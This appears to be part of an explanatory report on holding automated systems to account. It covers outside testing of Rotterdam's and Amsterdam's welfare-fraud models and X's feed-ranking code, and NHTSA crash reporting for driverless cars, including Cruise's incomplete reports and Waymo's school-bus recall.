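Source code is less informative when a system has learned its rules from data. The code may contain only the instructions for training and running the model, while the patterns it learned are in a separate file. Without that file, an outsider can't calculate anyone's score.

Rotterdam used a model between 2017 and 2021 to decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The model combined 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, language skills and family situation, in hundreds of small decision trees. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED first obtained the code and documentation. The city later gave them the trained model too, when it faced possible legal action under freedom-of-information law.

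This let them enter an invented claimant, change one characteristic, and see how the score moved. If a single man without children scores 0.55 and an otherwise identical woman scores 0.60, the difference must come from her sex. In the tests the reporters published in 2023, being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch could all raise a person's score.

Changing one answer at a time in experiments like this can produce unrealistic profiles, such as a claimant who has lived in Rotterdam for 40 years but arrived in the Netherlands last spring. The reporters reduced this problem by using the model's training data to see how scores varied among realistic combinations of answers. They lacked a complete record of the people the city had investigated because of the model and what investigators then found, so they could show which characteristics raised a person's score, but not how many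 innocent people the city had investigated because of it.

Rotterdam had stopped using the model before the reporters published their test results, partly because the city's own auditors had warned about bias. The tests came too late to protect anyone there, but they gave other cities specific reasons to examine similar models.

### Amsterdam tests its own replacement

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. It used 15 characteristics and a method whose results people can interpret. The city left out obvious markers such as nationality and tested the model for bias before using it. It also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, though the council opposed the project.

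The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others. The developers adjusted the weight of different groups in the training data, and the difference shrank on old files. In 2023 the city tried the revised model on real applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the project.

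Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported all this in 2025, after the city gave them several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants. No one could have predicted the result by inspecting the code. The code did what the developers intended, but the new applicants differed from the people in the old files.

Amsterdam was unusually open about its pilot and unusually willing to stop it. The openness may have contributed to the decision to stop, because a city that has announced a trial and said what it will measure finds it harder to continue after bad results. But the pilot was small and few people depended on it. Dropping a system that hundreds of caseworkers already used would be much harder, as the seven months it took to pause OxRec suggest.

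### What X published

In March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code that chooses posts for its main feed. It withheld the trained models, the data used to train them, and the parts that handle advertising and harmful content, so outsiders could not run a post through the system to find out how many people would see it.

The release was still informative. The system predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds up the results. X's documentation gave some of the weights, including 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes.

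X's formula gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5. Suppose the system predicts a 20 percent chance that a user will like a holiday photo and a 1 percent chance that she will reply. The photo scores 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235. An angry political post with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply scores 0.43, so it ranks higher. Researchers could conclude that the formula favoured posts that start conversations, including arguments. They couldn't tell which posts the model would rate as likely to get replies, because those predictions depended on parts of the system that X had not released.

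In January 2026 X released code for a newer system built on the technology behind its chatbot Grok. This time it left out the weights, so outsiders could no longer do even the simple calculation above.

Researchers can learn more about what the feed does to users by observing it than by reading its code. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that the algorithm chose for volunteers with the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed them more posts that were emotional and hostile to political opponents. The researchers ran the experiment before the 2023 release and did not need the code.

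The public also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. A mismatch can occur without any apparent wish to deceive, as it did when the Dutch service ran an OxRec formula that differed from the published one.

### What each level of access allows

| Access | Case | What outsiders could check | What they still couldn't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description or formula | OxRec's published method; BOSCO's specification | Whether the design is lawful and sensible | Whether the program follows the design |
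| Code | Inspection of OxRec | Whether the program follows the design | How many real people the faults affected |
| Code without the trained model | X | Which reactions the formula rewards | How a given post would score |
| Working model | Rotterdam | How each characteristic changes a score | How often the model flagged people wrongly in use |
| Model and real results | Amsterdam | Whom the model wrongly flagged | Whether a later version would do better |

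More access isn't always more useful. Van Dijck needed only a list of questions to identify a possible proxy for ethnicity, and would not have found it faster in thousands of lines of code. Outsiders should ask for the least material that can answer their question, partly because it is easier to obtain. Checking whether a program discriminates usually requires its results for real people in each group, while checking for programming mistakes requires the code or a way to test it.

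### Security and gaming

Authorities usually give two reasons for refusing access. Hackers might find weaknesses in the code, and people might learn how to cheat the system.

The Spanish government argued that releasing BOSCO's code would create a security risk. This argument has some force because the program connects to official records of people's income and families. But an authority can remove passwords and personal data before releasing code, and the rules for granting a discount do not reveal how to break into a tax database. The Supreme Court also thought that officials who expect outsiders to read their code have a reason to make it more secure, and that independent readers may find weaknesses before attackers do. This is plausible, but it depends on competent people examining the code and on the authority fixing what they find.

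The risk of gaming depends on whether people can change their answers without changing the facts. BOSCO checks official records, so an applicant who knows the income limit can't simply claim to earn less. OxRec relies largely on age, convictions and other facts that a suspect can't alter. He could lie about drugs or alcohol, but he could probably guess without seeing the formula that heavy drinking will count against him, and the questions have been public for years.

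The objection that disclosure helps people game the system is stronger for X and for fraud models. A spammer who knows that a reply counts as much as 27 likes can write posts that provoke replies. If a welfare office published the exact pattern that triggers an investigation, organised fraudsters could avoid it, but honest claimants whose unusual circumstances fit the pattern could not. In such cases, an authority can reasonably keep the thresholds confidential and publish error rates for each group instead.

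Real case data raise a more serious concern about people's privacy. Welfare and probation files contain details of illness, addiction and family life, and removing names may not be enough to conceal their identities when a record has 315 fields. Authorities can instead run a researcher's test on their own computers and return only the totals.

Confidential inspection is another compromise. The Dutch inspectors read code that the public has not seen, then published its faults in enough detail for anyone to understand them, including the wrong weight, given to three decimal places. But nobody inspected OxRec this way until it had been in use for almost seven years.

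A simpler check would have exposed the swapped formulas without revealing any code. The probation service could have made up 20 people, published their answers to the 13 questions, and listed the percentages its program gave them. Anyone with the published formula could then have done the same calculations and found that the results didn't match.

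## What changes when the recipient can take the system off the road?

The Dutch probation service kept using OxRec for about seven months after inspectors told its board about the faults. A company that runs driverless cars in the United States might not get that much time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, can order a recall of unsafe driving software. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend the permit a company needs to run cars without drivers in the state. Both agencies depend heavily on the companies to tell them what went wrong.

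### Which crashes, and by when

Since 2021, NHTSA has required crash reports under a standing general order. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person stays responsible. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), runs until April 2028.

A company must report certain crashes on public roads if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so handing control back to the driver at the last second doesn't remove the duty to report. The order also covers crashes that a car allegedly helped to cause without touching anyone, for example by braking suddenly and making two cars behind it collide. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't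 checked the facts.

A crash counts as serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The 2025 amendment relaxed several of the rules.

| | Until June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious crash | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days |
| Tow-away with no other serious result | Same deadlines, for both kinds of system | Five days for automated driving; no report for Level 2 |
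| Lesser crash, automated driving only | Monthly report, whatever the damage | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or no other vehicle was involved |

According to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order altogether. The crashes that no longer need a report are mostly minor ones caused by other drivers, such as when a car rolls into a stopped robotaxi and scratches it. NHTSA loses little safety information by leaving these out, but their removal lowers crash totals after June 2025 even if driving hasn't improved.

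NHTSA publishes the reports, but a company can ask it to withhold the three items that would best help an outsider understand why a crash happened: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the parts of the written narrative that contain business secrets. NHTSA itself sees the full report. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

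### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when one of them hit a woman on 2 October 2023. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, which Cruise signed a year later, a hit-and-run driver in the next lane struck the woman first and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet.

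A human driver might also have failed to avoid the collision. The dragging was much stronger evidence against the software, because the car drove on with a person beneath it.

On 3 October Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included the dragging. Neither the one-day report it filed later that day nor its ten-day report on 11 October mentioned the car's second movement. On 3 November Cruise described the dragging for the first time in a report under the order.

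The video California's regulators originally saw ended when the car first stopped, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. The DMV said it learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, and then had to ask Cruise for the rest of the footage. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video. A law firm hired to investigate later found that staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The omission came out quickly because Cruise had to answer to more than one agency, and the agencies talked to each other.

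On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update, The Independent reported.

The fines came later and were small for a company of GM's size. SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) also reports a $112,500 fine from the state's utilities commission and a settlement with the woman, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million. In a federal criminal case, Cruise admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

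NHTSA's $1.5 million penalty may have been close to the maximum for the two incomplete reports. The first went uncorrected for 31 days and the second for 23, and the current daily maximum for those 54 days adds up to $1,505,196. The permit suspension cost Cruise far more, because it couldn't earn fares in San Francisco without the permit. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

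The consent order also made Cruise give NHTSA information that the standing order doesn't require from anyone. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report its miles in each zip code, its software changes, and its cars' known traffic violations, including those that hadn't led to a ticket.

### Waymo and the school buses

The standing order doesn't require a crash report when a car breaks a traffic law without hitting anything. On 22 September 2025, a car belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped for a school bus in Atlanta and then drove around it while children were getting off. It hit nobody, so Waymo didn't have to report the incident. Michigan Public (2025) traces the federal inquiry to a news report and says a local television station aired video of a Waymo driving around a school bus.

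NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one incident and no crashes. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency reasoned that similar incidents had very probably happened already.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software treated some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and they drove on.

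Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and installed a fix on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stay off the roads when children travelled to and from school. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo agreed to a recall but not to the pause, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

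The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 cars. All of them already had the new software, so none had to leave the road. The filing was still useful because it put Waymo's explanation and the date of its fix on the public record, where others could compare them with what the cars did next.

Austin's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. By late January the district had documented 23 Waymo violations, some of them after the recall, according to Education Week (2026).

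The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, examined one of the later cases. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo stopped for a bus on 12 January and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. Correcting the fault described in Waymo's recall filing would not have prevented the assistant's mistake.

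On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. The incident total is confidential in NHTSA's filing, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

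Without the total and the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the fix helped. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix. Suppose Waymo's cars passed ten buses a month in those two months and four a month in the next six months of school. Twenty-four of the 44 incidents would have come after the fix, even though it cut the monthly number by 60 percent. Even so, four a month would still be too many for a fault Waymo had declared repaired.

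### Miles, and a fair comparison

Crash totals are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Suppose company A reports 60 crashes and company B reports 12. A's cars drove 20 million miles and B's drove 2 million, so A had 3 crashes per million miles and B had 6. B's cars therefore crashed twice as often per mile, despite the much lower total.

Suppose also that police records show 4 crashes per million miles for human drivers in the same city. B's rate is higher, but that doesn't show B is more dangerous, because police records leave out many minor crashes that the standing order covers. If only 4 of B's 12 crashes were serious enough for someone to call the police, its comparable rate is 2 per million, half the human rate. That result is fragile too, because two more such crashes would raise the rate to 3.

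The public can't make even the first of these calculations from the standing order alone. As IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains, companies must report their crashes but not their miles. (IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is a research group that car insurers fund.)

An early Californian comparison shows how large the second problem can be. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* calculated that test cars drove 42,017 miles per crash between 2014 and 2017, compared with about 500,000 for conventional cars, which makes the test cars look about twelve times worse. But their companies had to report any damage, and 60 percent of the crashed cars had suffered only a low impact. Human drivers leave many such crashes unreported.

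*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data, so it can cover every company that files reports. This method can't show whether a company's vehicles crash more or less often than human drivers do. For example, if a company eliminated its crashes at junctions and changed nothing else, rear-end crashes would make up a larger share of its total without becoming more common.

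### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the main peer-reviewed comparison, covers 56.7 million miles without anyone behind the wheel and sorts the crashes into eleven types. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates.

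The biggest difference was at junctions, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles than human drivers did. It had 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82 percent fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. It also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving only one vehicle. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

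Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, which has an interest in the result. However, the company had to report its crashes to NHTSA and risked a penalty if it left out the bad ones. It had more freedom in reporting its mileage, but a small exaggeration there would not explain such large differences. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10 percent, its crash rate would look only about 9 percent lower than it was.

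IIHS also concluded that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a study of insurance claims that found substantial reductions. But some of the advantage may come from where and how the cars drive. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human* reports that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's miles were driven without passengers, so there were fewer people in the car to injure. That can't explain why fewer pedestrians were injured, though slower streets might explain part of it.

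Waymo reports about 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It calculates that it had 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries than average drivers would have had, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. Serious crashes are so rare that this comparison is only informative after a very large number of miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) stated that 6.1 million miles with safety drivers on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions.

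A good average also doesn't rule out a serious fault in a particular situation. Waymo has since begun driving on freeways, and in 2026 it recalled software that could take a car into a closed construction zone at speed. The school-bus fault would hardly have affected the crash statistics, because Waymo knew of no collision caused by the fault.

### The number California used to collect

When there were fewer crash reports, people often judged self-driving cars by California's disengagement reports. Companies that tested cars with a safety driver had to tell the DMV each year how often the driver took over or the software gave up control. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

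Companies could rank higher by testing on easier roads. A company that tested for 10,000 miles in central San Francisco might record ten disengagements, while a rival that drove the same distance on quiet suburban roads recorded one. The rival would look ten times better even if its software were worse. A company could also improve its figure by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make its tests more dangerous. Companies had to judge for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety, and braking early out of caution could count the same as narrowly preventing a death.

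There was no human benchmark either, because nobody takes over from the driver of an ordinary car. A robotaxi without a safety driver has no disengagements in this sense, however often it contacts a remote assistant for help.

California's reports included miles driven, which NHTSA's standing order doesn't collect. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 study, could therefore show that companies' monthly accidents rose with the distance their cars drove in autonomous mode. But California's count was a poor measure of danger, and NHTSA's is much better.

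### Why companies answered, and what they could still leave out

The standing order works best when the event is easy to define. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January, the last day allowed, according to NHTSA (2026). NHTSA opened an investigation that month. A car hitting a pedestrian clearly required a report. Developers of general-purpose AI models also have to report serious incidents to regulators in the EU, but harm from a chatbot is rarely as easy to recognise.

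The recipient's powers mattered as much as the deadline. Austin's school district had better evidence than NHTSA about what the cars were doing around its buses, but it could only ask Waymo to stop, and Waymo refused. Waymo has, however, limited its own service when it faced a federal recall. In spring 2026, after finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent repair (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving because of the construction-zone fault.

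The penalty for omission has probably made companies more careful since Cruise, whose own review found four more reports that needed extra detail. But companies still write the narratives in their reports, and outsiders exposed the problem in both main cases. Another agency alerted the DMV to the dragging, and television footage and bus cameras revealed much of what Waymo's cars were doing around school buses. A company can much more easily leave out a fault that appears on an empty street at night, where only the car's own cameras record it.

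NHTSA could close two of the gaps by extending parts of Cruise's consent order to every company that runs driverless cars. If companies had been required to report known traffic violations, NHTSA would have learned of the school-bus problem without relying on a television station. Requiring them to report miles by zip code would let outsiders calculate crash rates for all the companies, not just those that choose to publish their mileage.
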